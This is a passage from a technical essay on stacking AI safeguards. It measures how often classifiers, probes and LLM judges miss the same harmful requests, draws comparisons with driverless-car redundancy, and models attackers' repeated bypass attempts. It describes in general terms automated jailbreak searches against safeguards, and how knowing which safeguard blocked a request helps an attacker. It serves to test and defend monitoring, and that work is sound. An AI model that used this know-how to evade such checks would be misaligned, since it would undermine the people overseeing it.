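Gottschalk and colleagues did not test physically different sensors, and they caution that their findings don't directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar. Their networks were also small and made errors on 8% to 34% of images in the ordinary tests, whereas Mobileye's argument concerns failures that happen once in tens of thousands of hours. The correlation between such rare failures could be much lower or higher. The study doesn't show that Mobileye's channels fail together, but it gives good reason to reject the billion-hour figure until there is evidence that they fail independently. Mobileye's second channel probably does make the car considerably safer, but nobody has established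 by how much.

Language-model developers can check this more easily, because they can run two safeguards on the same thousands of harmful prompts and count how many both miss.

### Vetoes and votes

The joint miss rate is the right measure if any safeguard can block a request by itself. Other rules for combining safeguards give different results. Suppose three independent safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones.

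| Rule for blocking | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one objects | 0.1% | 2.97% |
| At least two object | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| All three object | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

If any one of three safeguards can veto, and each independently raises false alarms at a rate of 0.01, the combined false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.99³ = 0.0297. This rule makes misses much rarer but nearly triples the false alarms. Requiring all three to agree before blocking has the opposite effect.

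When any one safeguard can block a request, it helps if their false alarms overlap. If all three safeguards wrongly flag exactly the same harmless requests, the combined false-alarm rate stays at 1%. The ideal pair of safeguards would miss different harmful requests but wrongly flag the same harmless ones.

A probe that passes only suspicious requests to a classifier follows the strictest blocking rule if the system blocks only what both flag. If each misses 10% of harmful requests, the pair misses 20% minus the share that both miss, which would otherwise be counted twice. That is 19% with φ = 0 and 15.4% with φ = 0.4. A higher correlation reduces misses under this rule, so developers need to know the blocking rule to tell whether correlation helps or hurts.

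### How driverless cars settle disagreements

A car cannot brake every time one of its channels detects a hazard. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* reports Mobileye's estimate that unnecessary braking would triple if any one of three sensors could trigger the brakes.

Weast treats unnecessary braking as a matter of comfort, because it causes no crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. But he notes that human drivers often follow too closely. A car that brakes hard for no reason on a busy motorway may well be hit from behind, so a false alarm can cause the kind of accident the safeguard is meant to prevent.

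Majority voting, the obvious alternative, can fail because many driving decisions have more than two options. Mobileye points out that there is no majority if one channel proposes turning left, another turning right and the third going straight ahead. Averaging the proposals wouldn't help either, because two good routes around an obstacle can average to a route straight into it.

Mobileye's solution has three parts. A primary system proposes a path, a guardian checks whether it is valid, and a fallback system supplies another path if the guardian rejects the first. According to Mobileye's presentation slides, if each part fails independently with probability at most ε, the combined error rate is of the order of ε². The reason is that two parts must fail:

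- The primary's path is bad and the guardian accepts it: ε².
- The primary's path is bad, the guardian rejects it, and the fallback's path is also bad: ε²(1 − ε).
- The primary's path is good, but the guardian rejects it and the fallback's path is bad: ε²(1 − ε).

The total error rate is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a two-out-of-three vote. With ε = 1%, it is about 0.03%. This again assumes that errors are independent. A guardian that fails on the same inputs as the primary will approve the primary's worst mistakes.

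Other designs use different thresholds for intervention. *The Safety Shell* (2023) notes that if a single safety channel can trigger the fallback, the car is sensitive to that channel's false alarms. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, BMW's Personal Pilot L3 calculates safety limits separately from each sensor channel and switches to a safe fallback path when the car violates two or more of those limits. One mistaken channel therefore can't trigger the fallback by itself.

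In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), a voter excludes any perception model whose output differs greatly from the others before the car combines the results. This works well if the excluded model is wrong, but if the other models share a mistake, the voter may discard the only correct answer. The design also has a simpler backup path without AI, which should help if that path can still detect the obstacle.

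Disagreement between channels can be dangerous even when every channel is working. Drago and colleagues modelled four designs for a highway car, including one with three channels that vote. The channels run different software, so healthy ones sometimes disagree. If there is no majority, the car performs a pre-planned emergency manoeuvre, which they assumed would succeed 85% of the time. The voting design was the least safe of the four over the period studied when such disagreements were frequent (one per 10,000 hours), but it kept running longer than the others when they were rare.

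Making a car's channels more different may reduce the failures they share, but it also gives the car more disagreements to settle while it is moving, a problem that chatbots mostly don't have.

### Why a language-model stack can give each safeguard a veto

A safeguard in a chat system usually has only two options, to allow a response or to block it, so there are no competing paths to reconcile. Every block leads to the same prepared fallback, and the system can hold the text while it decides. A mistaken block may deny someone an answer, but it won't cause a rear-end collision, as mistaken braking can.

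Vetoes are therefore a sensible default for severe harms, but false alarms limit how many safeguards a developer should add. Suppose a developer adds independent safeguards one at a time in the earlier example of a million requests, 10 of them harmful. Each safeguard misses 10% of harmful requests, wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and can block a request on its own. *H* is again the expected harm prevented by one correct block, and *c* is the loss from one wrong block.

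| Safeguard added | Extra harmful requests caught | Extra harmless requests blocked | Worthwhile if |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 10,000 | *H* > 1,100*c* |
| Second | 0.9 | 9,900 | *H* > 11,000*c* |
| Third | 0.09 | 9,800 | *H* > 109,000*c* |

Each added safeguard has to justify almost as many false alarms as the one before it, with a tenth of the benefit. If φ = 0.4 between the first two, the second catches only 0.54 extra requests, and *H* has to be more than 18,000 times *c* to justify adding it. These calculations assume a fixed mix of requests, but people searching for bypasses will change that mix.

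When the risk is help with biological weapons, even a third safeguard able to block requests on its own may be worth having. For milder harms, a developer could keep the second safeguard but make its false alarms less disruptive. The system might send a request flagged by only one safeguard to a slower, more accurate check, and immediately block a request flagged by both.

BMW's rule is a better model for steps where interrupting an agent would be harmful. If one safeguard flags a problem, the agent could pause at its next prepared stopping point, and if two do, it could stop at once. Any single safeguard should still be able to block an irreversible action, such as deleting the old database, because waiting before such an action usually does little harm.

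## Measuring whether safeguards fail together

The joint-miss formula is only useful with figures from real safeguards, which few people have measured, but two studies did. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards for chat models against an automated search for bypasses. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested five safeguards that check an agent's actions before they run, without anyone trying to bypass them.

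### Three different questions

"Do these safeguards fail together?" can mean several things. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions:

- **Are the same harmful behaviours reachable past each safeguard?** Testers attack each safeguard separately and compare the lists of behaviours that got through.
- **Do two safeguards miss the same input?** Testers give both safeguards exactly the same prompts.
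- **What gets through the assembled stack?** Testers attack all the safeguards at once, in the order in which they will run.

Here, a "behaviour" is something harmful that a person might want from the model, such as a phishing email. The person could ask for it in many ways.

Suppose a chatbot has two classifiers, A and B. One wording of the phishing request gets past A but not B, and another gets past B but not A. Each classifier can be bypassed separately, but a test on those two prompts would find no shared misses. Neither result shows whether some other wording would get past both, so testers have to attack the two classifiers together to find out.

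The joint-miss formula applies to shared inputs, so using it with a φ taken from separate attacks won't give the stack's joint miss rate.

### Seven safeguards around two small models

Alotaibi and Ahmed used two open models from 2023, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B, which are far weaker than current ones. Llama 2 refuses much more readily than Vicuna. The safeguards were:

- two filters that look for statistically unusual text
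- two probes that read the model's activity at different depths
- a classifier with 8 billion parameters, called the guard model
- a prompt that reminds the model to refuse harmful requests
- a "perturbation aggregator", which has the model answer several slightly altered copies of a request and follows the majority.

The study ran an automated search against each safeguard for each of 100 harmful behaviours, and repeated everything three times. Another language model judged whether the resulting answers were harmful.

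The search succeeded 74% of the time against Vicuna with no safeguards and 3% of the time with the guard model. With any one of the other six safeguards, it still succeeded 65% to 75% of the time.

#### The same behaviours

Excluding the guard model, correlations for the 15 pairs of safeguards on Vicuna ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Repeated runs against Vicuna with no safeguards had a similar average correlation, 0.62, because the search tended to succeed on the same behaviours each time. The correlations between safeguards are therefore not strong evidence of shared weaknesses.

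The two probes had the highest correlation of any pair, but it was only 0.026 above the control average. The three estimates behind that average differed by up to 0.094, so the study can't distinguish any pair from the control.

The safeguards still aren't independent, since 0.6 is far from zero. Most of the association seems to come from some behaviours being easier to obtain than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty model. Adjusting for how often each behaviour succeeded with no safeguard reduced the average correlation by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama 2 the same adjustment reduced it by only 34%, so the share due to difficulty depends heavily on the model.

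The guard model's correlations with the other safeguards were much lower, between 0.01 and 0.11, but these low values don't show diversity. The guard model failed 3% of the time and one of the text filters failed 72% of the time. With those failure rates, φ cannot exceed about 0.11, and the correlation between the two was about that high. Nearly everything that got past the guard model also got past that filter.

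#### The same inputs

The researchers then gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts, taken from the end of each search. On Vicuna, one text filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any of the prompts. Both were also perfectly correlated with having no safeguard.

A high block rate can mislead too. On Llama 2, the other probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, or 64%. But Llama 2 would have refused most of those prompts anyway, and the pattern of harmful answers was almost the same as with no safeguard (φ = 0.965).

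#### The assembled stack

Finally, the researchers attacked several safeguards at once and compared the results with a prediction based on the separate attacks. Under this prediction, a behaviour is reachable only if the search got it past each of those safeguards separately.

| Stack | Best single safeguard | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Vicuna, six without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
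| Vicuna, both text filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Vicuna, both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Vicuna, one probe and the reminder prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Vicuna, one text filter and the aggregator | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| Llama 2, six without the guard model | 5% | 1% | 6% |

The figures are the share of behaviours that got through, so lower is better. The prediction was too optimistic for every stack without the guard model. Multiplying the six separate success rates on Vicuna would have given a much less accurate prediction still, with only 14% of behaviours getting through.

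None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six-part stack on Vicuna improved on its best member by 7.4 percentage points, less than the predicted 17.4.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the safeguards. Chance may explain a good part of it. The search doesn't find the same bypasses every time, and the prediction requires it to succeed in several separate runs. With no safeguards, each run succeeds on 74% of behaviours and φ = 0.62, so two runs both succeed on

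0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67%.

Comparing two runs in this way would therefore give a prediction of 67% for a model with no protection, when a single run gets 74%. That difference is about the size of the gap for the four pairs. Either way, the prediction is too low, and attacking the assembled stack avoids the problem.

#### Harmless prompts

Interactions between safeguards better explain the refusals of harmless prompts. The researchers gave Vicuna 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones. Without safeguards, the model refused eight. When the researchers tested the safeguards one at a time, at least one led to a refusal for 60 of the prompts. The full stack led to refusals for 83, including 23 that were not refused with any single safeguard.

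This result did not come from a search, and all three repeats matched, so chance is not a plausible cause. The reminder prompt and the aggregator both change how the model responds, so the probes read altered activity. Testing one safeguard at a time can't reveal this interaction.

The 83% false-alarm rate comes from harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. These are unusually likely to cause false alarms, so the figure does not apply to ordinary traffic, but it is still very high. Five of the seven safeguards made no clear difference to the search's success on Vicuna, yet all five ran on every harmless prompt.

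#### A different search

The guard model, which looks like the one safeguard worth keeping, had a 3% miss rate against the original search but a 19% miss rate against another kind of search that made about a thirtieth as many attempts. Against the other six safeguards, the second search did much worse than the original. Any report of a miss rate, or of a correlation calculated from it, therefore needs to describe the attack used.

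The grading was also imperfect. When the same answer was graded again, the verdict on whether it was harmful changed 4.7% of the time. One researcher labelled 618 answers by hand, mostly difficult ones. Using those labels raised the success rates slightly, and no pair without the guard model then exceeded the control.

### Rules and model judges for agent actions

Yang studied five safeguards that inspect each action an agent proposes, such as a command to delete files. One was a set of 174 hand-written text patterns. The other four were "judges", language models that read the action and decide whether to allow it. The judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5.

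The test had 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. Here is how two of the pairs performed:

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and the Opus judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| The Haiku and Opus judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The Opus judge missed 59 harmful actions. The rules caught 52 of them and the Haiku judge caught 30, even though the rules were less accurate than Haiku overall.

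#### Multiplication-equivalent layers

To make such results easier to compare, Yang asks how many independent safeguards would produce the same joint miss rate. The answer is the number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*),

where *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which is √(*p*₁*p*₂) for two safeguards.

For the Haiku and Opus judges, *g* = 0.105, so

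*n* = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = 2.96 / 2.25 ≈ 1.3.

The company pays for two judges and gets the equivalent of about one and a third. For the rules and the Opus judge, *g* = √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, and

*n* = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = 4.38 / 2.13 ≈ 2.1.

Across all the pairs, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules plus one judge were worth 1.8 to 2.1.

The measure can exceed 1 even when one safeguard adds nothing. This happens if one safeguard misses 50% of cases, another misses 5%, and the first also misses everything the second misses. The formula then gives ln(0.05)/ln(0.158) ≈ 1.6, although the first safeguard catches nothing that the second doesn't. Developers should therefore report the value for complete overlap next to the measured one, as Yang does. For the two pairs in the table, the complete-overlap value was close to 1.

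#### How far the result for rules can be trusted

Yang did not establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. With only seven joint misses, the true joint-miss rate for the rules and the Opus judge could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. Before collecting the new data from the Claude judges, Yang set a standard for declaring independence, and none of the four pairings of the rules with a judge met it.

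The test cases also came from the project that wrote the rules. The project tuned its rules on one set of cases and patched them after seeing failures on another. The remaining set covered subjects the rules were not designed for, such as cloud accounts. The rules missed 46 of the 87 harmful actions in that set, so they would add little protection there even if they failed independently of the other safeguards.

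The weakest result came from an outside collection of risky code snippets. Of the 558 that Yang analysed, the rules missed 431 and the Claude judges missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, pairs of the rules and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, down from 0.86 to 1.10 on the project's own cases, where they had looked nearly independent. Two judges still overlapped more than the rules and a judge did.

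#### Counting escalations

A judge could also send an action to a person for review, and the GPT-5.5 judge did this for 47 of the 560 harmful actions. If these escalations count as catches, it missed 1.4% of the harmful actions and was easily the most accurate judge. If they count as misses, its miss rate was 9.8%, about the same as the Haiku and Opus judges' rates when their own escalations count as catches.

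This choice reversed five of the study's conclusions. For example, the three Claude judges together missed 26 harmful actions, and adding GPT-5.5 appeared to catch 21 of them. Eight of those 21 catches were escalations.

An escalation is a catch only if someone responds to it. A company that has reviewers only during working hours could count escalations in those hours as catches and the rest as misses.

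#### An unrequested model version

Yang sent the actions to the Opus judge in 112 batches and requested Opus 5 each time, but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. For 36 of those, the only sign of the change was the log field recording which model had replied.

The older model handled 79% of the harmful actions involving cloud systems and similar subjects, but only 32% of those in the set used to tune the rules. A safeguard's fallback might have caused this, since Anthropic reroutes some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but Yang draws no conclusion about the cause. Without the log, a developer would have attributed the older model's mistakes to the newer one.

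#### Which additional safeguard helps most

Yang also added a safeguard to each possible stack of three judges. With escalations counted as misses, adding the rules caught 17 to 28 more harmful actions, depending on the stack, while adding the fourth judge caught 0 to 13 more.

A more accurate safeguard did not necessarily help. An extra pack of rules for cloud systems reduced the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing that any of the three-judge stacks had missed.

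Using a judge from a different company also did little to reduce shared misses. Yang tested a DeepSeek judge on 431 of the harmful actions, and its misses overlapped with those of the other judges about as much as the Claude judges' misses overlapped with one another. The DeepSeek judge and GPT-5.5 together were worth 1.3 layers. The company in the earlier worked example bought its monitor from another developer partly for independence, and it may have gained little.

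### What causes the overlap?

Both studies find that safeguards fail together more often than independence would imply. Neither shows that a shared base model is the reason.

Alotaibi and Ahmed expected the seven safeguards' misses to overlap because they all protected the same model. But difficulty accounted for much of the overlap, and the rest was no larger than the variation between runs, so their results didn't require a shared model as an explanation. In Yang's data, difficulty could account for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how it was measured and whether escalations counted as catches. The similar overlap between judges from different companies suggests that misses can be correlated without a shared base model, although the companies may well have trained on much of the same text.

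A clearer test would change only what the safeguards share. A developer could train one classifier from the main model's base and another from an unrelated base, using the same data and rules, and compare how often each misses harmful requests that the main model fails to refuse. If the two were equally accurate overall but the related classifier missed more of these requests, the shared base would be a likely cause.

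The studies' results for simple text checks differ. Yang's rules had almost no correlation with the judges, but the two text filters on Vicuna had correlations of around 0.6 with most other safeguards. The most likely reason is that the search for bypasses found prompts that the filters let through. Yang warns that somebody who knew the rules could bypass them too.

### A measurement procedure

The following procedure combines the two studies' methods.

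1. **Define a miss before testing.** Decide whether an escalation, a warning or a partial answer counts. If the answer depends on staffing, calculate the results both ways.
2. **Use the same inputs for every safeguard.** Include any safeguard that normally sees only what another one flags. For each input, record what every safeguard did, so that it is possible to count joint misses directly.
3. **Run the same inputs with no safeguards.** Some harmful prompts will fail because the model cannot or will not answer. Blocking them adds little protection, and they should not improve a safeguard's score.
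4. **Repeat the attacks at least three times.** On Llama 2, the first two runs with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.50, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it. After the third run, the average control fell to 0.30 and eight pairs were above it. The apparent result had come from having too few runs.
5. **Attack the assembled stack.** Use the versions, thresholds and order that customers will get. Test the stack without its strongest safeguard as well, since otherwise that safeguard may hide the fact that the others do nothing.
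6. **Send harmless prompts through the assembled stack.** Use both ordinary traffic and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. One of the probes on Vicuna wrongly blocked about 2% of a general set of prompts but 26% of the harmless counterparts.
7. **Record which model answered each call.** Check this before calculating anything, because a change of version may affect one subject much more than another.

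The safeguards must not see the testers' descriptions of the actions either, because real actions do not come with a description that reveals whether they are dangerous. When Yang let the DeepSeek judge read the human-written description of each action, its misses on the cloud-related set fell from five to zero.

This procedure works best for mediocre safeguards. If two safeguards together miss nothing in 300 attempts, as the full stack did on Llama 2, their correlation cannot be measured. The result only shows that the joint miss rate on that test is probably below 1% (three divided by the number of attempts). Alotaibi and Ahmed consider measuring correlation between strong safeguards an unsolved problem.

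One partial solution is to loosen both thresholds until each safeguard misses a reasonable number of cases, and then see whether they miss the same ones. This could reveal an obvious shared weakness, such as a language that both handle poorly. It can't establish the correlation at the normal thresholds, because that correlation may be quite different. In the image-recognition experiments of Gottschalk and colleagues, the correlation varied greatly with how confident the networks were.

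### Estimating misses from deployment logs

Test prompts may not resemble what users send. Deployment logs contain real requests, but nobody knows how many harmful ones both safeguards missed. Capture–recapture, a statistical method, estimates this number from two incomplete counts. Ecologists developed it to count wild animals, and road-safety researchers use it to count injuries.

Sango, Testa and colleagues (2016), in *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa*, used capture-recapture in Bamako, Mali. Over four months, the police recorded 1,432 crash victims and health facilities recorded 3,587. The researchers matched 603 people across the two sets of records, so health facilities had recorded 42% of the victims known to the police. If they had also recorded 42% of all victims, there were about 8,500 in total, including about 4,100 in neither set.

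For two safeguards, the same reasoning gives

estimated cases that both missed = (caught only by A × caught only by B) / caught by both.

#### A worked example

Yang's test cases are labeled, so they can show how well the method works. Suppose the safeguards had been running in deployment, and the company knew only about the harmful actions that at least one safeguard caught.

| | Haiku and Opus judges | Rules and the Opus judge |
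|---|---|---|
| Caught by both | 471 | 433 |
| Caught only by the one named first | 30 | 52 |
| Caught only by the Opus judge | 30 | 68 |
| Estimated cases that both missed | 30 × 30 / 471 = 1.9 | 52 × 68 / 433 = 8.2 |
| Cases that both really missed | 29 | 7 |

The estimate is close for the rules and the Opus judge, but too low by a factor of 15 for the two judges. The company would think the judges had caught 531 of about 533 harmful actions (99.6%), when they had caught 531 of 560 (94.8%).

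The method goes wrong because it estimates each safeguard's catch rate from the cases that the other one caught. The Opus judge caught 94% of the actions that Haiku caught, and the calculation applies that rate to the actions that Haiku missed. But those were harder, and Opus caught only 51% of them. Positive correlation always increases the overlap between the two sets of catches, so the safeguards look more complete than they are.

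*Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) expresses the independence assumption as an odds ratio of 1. If the true odds ratio is known, multiplying the estimate by it corrects the error. For the two judges, the odds ratio is

(471 × 29) / (30 × 30) = 15.2,

and 15.2 × 1.9 gives the right answer of 29. Unfortunately, this calculation uses the 29 joint misses that the company is trying to estimate. A developer could borrow the odds ratio from a labelled test, but only by assuming that it is the same for real traffic.

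*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) reports this problem with text classifiers. A keyword filter and a classifier that considered meaning together found 75 relevant items in a sample of 2,000, and capture–recapture estimated a total of 91. The two classifiers were positively correlated, so the true total was probably higher. An estimate from two similar safeguards is likewise best treated as a rough minimum.

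Using the method on safeguards has two further requirements. First, both safeguards must screen all the traffic. If a classifier screens only what a probe has flagged, it cannot catch anything the probe missed, so the formula will always estimate zero joint misses. Second, staff must confirm that the flagged cases are harmful. Otherwise, if the two safeguards' false alarms are unrelated, many will be counted as harmful cases that one safeguard caught and the other missed, which will inflate the estimate.

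#### Adding a random audit

A better approach replaces one of the safeguards with a random sample. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes this for disease records. A random sample is independent of the other source by design, however biased that source is.

For a language model, the calculation is simple. Suppose that a company handles a million conversations, and that staff confirm 400 of the flagged ones as harmful. Reviewers then read a random 10,000 of the rest and find two more harmful conversations. The estimated number of misses is

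999,600 × 2/10,000 ≈ 200,

so the safeguards caught about two-thirds of the harmful conversations. With only two cases in the audit, the uncertainty is large. The true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 720.

If harmful requests are as rare as the 10 in a million in the earlier example, an audit of this size will almost certainly find nothing. The company can instead sample more heavily where misses are likely, such as among conversations that scored just below the probe's threshold, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) allows for such a stratified sample. Some of the sample should still come from low-scoring conversations, because a request that the probe misses completely will have a low score.

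An audit's accuracy also depends on who reviews the sample. *MCPHunt* (2026) drew a random 150 of the 698 agent records in which its detector had found no leaked data, and had a language model check them. A model costs much less than human reviewers and raises fewer privacy concerns. But if it misses the same kinds of cases as the safeguards, the audit will repeat their undercount, so people should check at least part of the sample.

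### Stating the result in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), one common argument is that several layers of protection together meet a safety criterion. Evidence for this argument should come from testing the layers together. The joint miss rate should be reported first, because φ and the number of equivalent layers are hard to interpret without it.

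*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a useful format, in a trial safety case for a coding agent. Alongside each claim, it records the dependencies behind the argument and the "defeaters", which are facts that would undermine the claim. An entry for Yang's rules and Opus judge might read:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Together, the two safeguards missed 7 of 560 harmful test actions (1.3%, with a 95% interval of 0.5% to 2.6%) |
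| Conditions | The developers wrote the test actions, and nobody adapted them to get past the safeguards |
| Definition | An escalation counts as a catch |
| Versions | The test requested Opus 5, but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of 112 batches |
| Dependencies | Somebody reviews every escalation before the action runs |
| Defeaters | A new judge version; an attack aimed at both safeguards; actions in subjects that the rules don't cover |
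| Harmless actions | The judge alone wrongly flagged 16 of 379; the combined rate still needs measuring |

The entry's claim does not include or depend on independence between the safeguards. Multiplying this 1.3% by the miss rate of a third safeguard would require separate evidence that the third fails independently of the others.

A low joint miss rate can still leave a high chance of at least one miss when there are many attempts. The trial safety case's top-level claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. If an agent proposed 100 harmful actions in that time, and each had a 1.3% chance of passing both safeguards, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one got through. The safety case would then have to show that very few such actions will occur, or that most of those that get through will do little damage.

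By the same rule as for test driving, showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful actions get past both safeguards takes about 30,000 harmful test actions, with none missed by both. As with Mobileye's two channels, testing each safeguard separately would take far fewer test actions, but only by assuming that the safeguards fail independently.

Calculating confidence in a safety case can involve the same assumption. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines a method that treats separate claims as independent, and gives the example of claims about incident monitoring, updates to the safety case and emergency shutdown. The same team and budget might support all three, so if that team is overwhelmed, all three claims could become false at once.

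When nobody has measured the joint miss rate of two safeguards, the cautious choice is to claim only the miss rate of the better one. Even that rate needs to be checked with all the safeguards running together, because those that change the model's instructions or answers can affect how the others perform.

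## Accounting for people who try to get past the safeguards

A miss rate from a set of test prompts predicts the next request well only if that request resembles the tests. People who want harmful output will try to find requests that don't. They can drop whatever failed, keep whatever nearly worked, and continue for as long as their resources allow. The same guard model missed 3% of behaviours under one attacker's search and 19% under another's, with nothing else changed.

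### Why driving can use failure rates

Most faults in a car are unrelated to how well the car would cope with them. Similarly, how hard it rains on a car doesn't depend on how good its lidar is. If a sensor fault disables a car once every 10 million hours, a company that runs 1,000 cars for ten hours a day, or 10,000 hours in total, should expect one such fault about every 1,000 days. This estimate works because the expected number of faults depends on the hours driven, and because a worn-out sensor in one car doesn't make sensors fail in the others.

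People do attack driverless cars. Security researchers have shown in the laboratory that one specially shaped object can mislead a car's camera and lidar together, which defeats the protection normally gained from using physically different sensors. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. But we can't calculate a rate per kilometre from these examples, so the reliability figures in the earlier sections are best read as excluding attacks.

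The car industry deals with attacks on vehicle electronics under a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. Engineers who follow it analyse threats instead of calculating how often parts wear out. One method in the standard rates an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and opportunity it requires. For language models, rating attacks this way is a much better practice to borrow than calculating failure rates.

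Attacks on language models are also usually easier to repeat than physical attacks on cars. A protester who stops cars with traffic cones has to walk up to each one. A bypass of a language model's safeguards is usually text, so once one person finds it, thousands can paste it. A remote attack on a fleet's software would be more like a bypass, since the same attack might work on every car with the same version.

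### Ten thousand attempts

Suppose a stack lets through one harmful attempt in 10,000. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% |

A script that sends a request every five seconds makes 10,000 attempts in about 14 hours. The public contest to break safeguards similar to Fable 5's drew about 100,000 attempts. If that many attempts were independent, a stack of safeguards would need a miss rate of about one in 144,000 to have even odds of blocking all of them.

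Real attempts aren't independent, so the 63% could be too high or too low. It could be too high if someone keeps sending the same failed prompt, since repeating it may gain them nothing, and too low if they learn from each refusal.

The figure of one in 10,000 is also ambiguous. It could mean that every attempt has the same small chance of success, or that one wording in 10,000 works every time. A test on random prompts can't easily distinguish the two. The second is far worse once somebody finds the wording, because anyone who has that wording can get past the safeguard every time until the developer repairs it.

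Some developers now report results that account for repeated attempts. In one test from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the attacker gets up to *n* attempts and can adjust its approach after each answer. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt.

This standard is much harder to meet than an average. On a fixed set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts, Astra refused 91.5% without its surrounding safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried ten such prompts on Astra and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work 59% of the time, and the other safeguards would have to catch it.

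A developer can also make repeated attempts harder. If it suspends an account after 20 blocked attempts, an attacker who needs 10,000 attempts has to find 500 accounts. The rule has to allow for false alarms, because if the safeguards wrongly block 1% of an honest customer's requests, that customer will be suspended after about 2,000 requests. Basing suspensions on the share of recent requests blocked would be fairer than using a lifetime total.

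Instead of suspending an account that it considers higher risk, OpenAI can switch Astra to a stricter setting that refuses most requests with both defensive and offensive uses. This does not address attackers who split a harmful project into permissible steps across several accounts, a threat OpenAI also plans for.

### When a second safeguard slows an attacker down

A common objection to redundancy in computer security is that whoever can defeat one system can defeat two copies of it. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that this depends on the attack. They consider an attacker who wants to corrupt a service that runs on several servers:

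- If each server has its own well-chosen password, *N* servers take about *N* times as much work as one.
- If all the servers contain the same hidden flaw, the additional servers add almost no work.
- If corrupting one server is enough to corrupt the whole service, additional servers only give the attacker more ways in.

All three cases can occur in a language-model stack. A bypass that works on refusal training may not work against a permission rule, so the attacker has to start again. But a gap in a written policy that several safeguards share is like the hidden flaw, and a probe that decides what the classifier sees is like the single server.

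The work a second safeguard adds for an attacker also depends on what the attacker can see. A three-digit lock has 1,000 combinations, but if it clicks whenever one digit is right, a thief can solve the digits separately in at most 30 tries. A chatbot that reveals which safeguard blocked a request gives away similar information. OpenAI gave outside testers of Astra feedback on decisions at different stages of the stack because such feedback helps testers find weak points. Ordinary users need to know that a safeguard has intervened, but rarely which one.

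Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for layers that are each especially strong against the attacks most likely to get through the others. Designing a second safeguard to catch what the first one misses is an example. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals of dangerous biology requests separately from its classifiers to make their failures less correlated. Separate training can remove some shared causes of failure, but it doesn't by itself make either safeguard stronger where the other is weak.

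To tailor safeguards, a developer needs results for each type of attack. In this invented example, the two safeguards' misses are independent within each type:

| Type of bypass | Share of current attempts | First safeguard misses | Second safeguard misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| B | 35% | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| C | 5% | 10% | 20% | 2% |

With the current mix, the joint miss rate is

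0.60 × 0.2% + 0.35 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.29%.

This looks excellent. It is well below the 1.1% we would expect from multiplying the two overall miss rates, because the safeguards complement each other on types A and B.

But attackers control the mix, so once they discover that type C works best, they will use it more. The joint miss rate will then rise towards 2%, seven times the original figure, without any change to the safeguards. A reviewer should therefore ask for the worst row as well as the average. The developer in this example would gain far more from a third safeguard designed for type C than from a better general-purpose one.

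Probability is still useful against deliberate attacks. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the system's owner doesn't know when the next successful attack will come, even if the attacker knows exactly what they are doing. Littlewood and Strigini suggest measuring the time to the first successful intrusion and treating what follows separately, because attackers may exploit a hole intensively until somebody fixes it.

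### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The release of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how much can depend on a single bypass when developers and governments have not agreed on how to measure bypasses.

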